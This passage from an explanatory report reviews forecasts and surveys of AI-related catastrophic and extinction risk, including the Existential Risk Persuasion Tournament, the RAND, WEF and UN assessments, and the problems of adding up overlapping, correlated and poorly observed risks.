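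| The life expectancy of people now alive, if success brings 1,400 years (Bostrom) | Yes; the limit is 97% |
| Only humanity's chance of long-term survival | Only if AI removes enough other extinction risk to make up for it |

Many longtermists use the standard in the last row, because extinction would also prevent every future life. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the EA Forum, disputes that extinction has this much moral weight. Better data on AI could show whether the real risk is nearer 1% or 50%, but it could not settle that disagreement.

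### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of answering short-term forecasting questions about world events. It published the results in 2023. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. The table gives each group's median estimates for the period up to 2100. The expert estimates for AI and nuclear war come from specialists in each danger.

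| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear war | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Participants spent months exchanging arguments, with prizes for persuasive ones, yet the two groups ended almost as far apart as they began. The institute then brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports that the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

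The sceptics and the worried group differed in their general assumptions about how quickly the world changes and which side has to prove its case. Sceptics thought that extraordinary claims needed very strong evidence, while the worried group thought that creating something cleverer than people was dangerous until someone showed otherwise. Misunderstanding does not explain their disagreement, since each group could describe the other's arguments and both expected fairly similar things over the next few years.

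Even shared evidence may not narrow the disagreement between such groups. Suppose both observe an event that is ten times as likely in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in a safe one. Someone who initially put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% should raise it to about 1%, and someone who put it at 25% should raise it to about 77%. Both have reasoned correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 25 percentage points to 76.

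The institute has since checked the tournament's short-term forecasts and found that both groups underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust the lower forecasts of AI's abilities, but it is weaker evidence about danger, since people who forecast well in the short term did not hold noticeably different views about long-term risk. The tournament also predates ChatGPT, so its numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

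None of these figures is an estimate of AI's net effect, because the question about AI covered only catastrophes it might cause, not any it might prevent. To estimate the net effect, the institute would have to ask for two estimates of the total risk from all causes, one with advanced AI and one without.

### An official assessment and two surveys

Jehn and colleagues describe RAND's 2024 assessment for the US government as an attempt to look 30 years ahead. RAND judged that catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade, mostly because of human activity. Its main point about AI is that the technology could amplify the dangers of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and destabilise economies, governments and essential infrastructure. Much of the harm from AI would then be counted in statistics about wars and epidemics. Because the law required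 an assessment of threats, the result is closer to a list of dangers than a comparison of dangers and benefits.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* draws on a survey from August and September 2025, in which more than 1,300 people in business, government, universities and civil society rated 33 risks by how severe the effects would be. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over the next two years but fifth over the next ten, the largest rise of any risk. Misinformation ranked second over two years and fourth over ten.

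The first *UN Global Risk Report*, published in July 2025, drew on a survey about 28 risks. The roughly 1,100 respondents came from 136 countries and included government officials, researchers and business leaders. Environmental dangers and misinformation ranked above AI and other new technologies. Respondents also considered misinformation among the dangers that international institutions were least prepared for.

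A risk's rank in such a survey does not show how likely it is. If people rate an all-out nuclear war 7 out of 7 for severity and a recession 4, the war ranks higher even if the recession is fifty times as likely. The labels are also broad, so one person who worries about "adverse outcomes of AI" may be thinking of lost jobs and another of extinction. A risk can also move up the list just because people worry less about something else. The surveys are still useful evidence of what officials and executives may be willing to fund.

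### Why the parts do not add up

Adding up AI's effects on each danger is difficult, first because the dangers overlap. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe this century is 5% from AI and 4% from pandemics, and that half of the pandemic risk comes from pathogens designed with AI. If the 5% already includes those pathogens, adding the two figures gives 9%, when the true total is about 7%. An AI catastrophe and a pandemic may also tend to happen together, because a war could make both more likely.

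Benefits and dangers are correlated too. Jones points out that the kind of AI most likely to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten humanity. If weak AI removed 1 percentage point of other risks and added half a point of its own, it would lower the total by half a point. If powerful AI removed 5 points and added 8, it would raise the total by 3. An optimist who expected the benefits of powerful AI and the dangers of weak AI would predict a reduction of 4.5 points, which neither kind would bring.

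The gains and dangers also arrive at different times. AI already helps people break into computers, while most of the hoped-for cures and clean energy are years away. At a discount rate of 3% a year, saving 100 lives 50 years from now counts the same as saving 23 today, and at 1% it counts the same as saving 61. Many philosophers think lives should not be discounted at all. Even without discounting, the order matters, because a catastrophe in 2030 would prevent the benefits expected in 2050.

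Finally, rare disasters leave few data. No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. At the usual 95% confidence level, 80 years without a nuclear attack are compatible with a yearly chance as high as 3.7%, which would make an attack almost certain within a century. Capable AI agents have existed for only a few years, so their record rules out almost nothing. Three years without a catastrophe would be compatible with a yearly chance of up to 63%.

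Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that a deeper problem with frontier AI is that nobody has a complete list of the events to which they should attach probabilities. An insurer normally estimates losses from how often an event happens and how much damage it does. That works for liver damage from a new drug, because doctors know what liver damage looks like. With frontier AI, people who rely on past experience will miss whatever has not happened yet.

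One proposal is for one team to write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters to estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The teams would be separate because people who have just written a vivid story may find it too believable. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Repeating the process would gradually reduce the number of events that no one has imagined.

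The method would still rely on judgement, and Carpenter and colleagues do not claim that it removes the uncertainty. They also designed it for harms, so to estimate a net effect, other teams would have to write equally detailed scenarios in which AI stops an epidemic or prevents a war, and the underwriters would have to judge those by the same standards.
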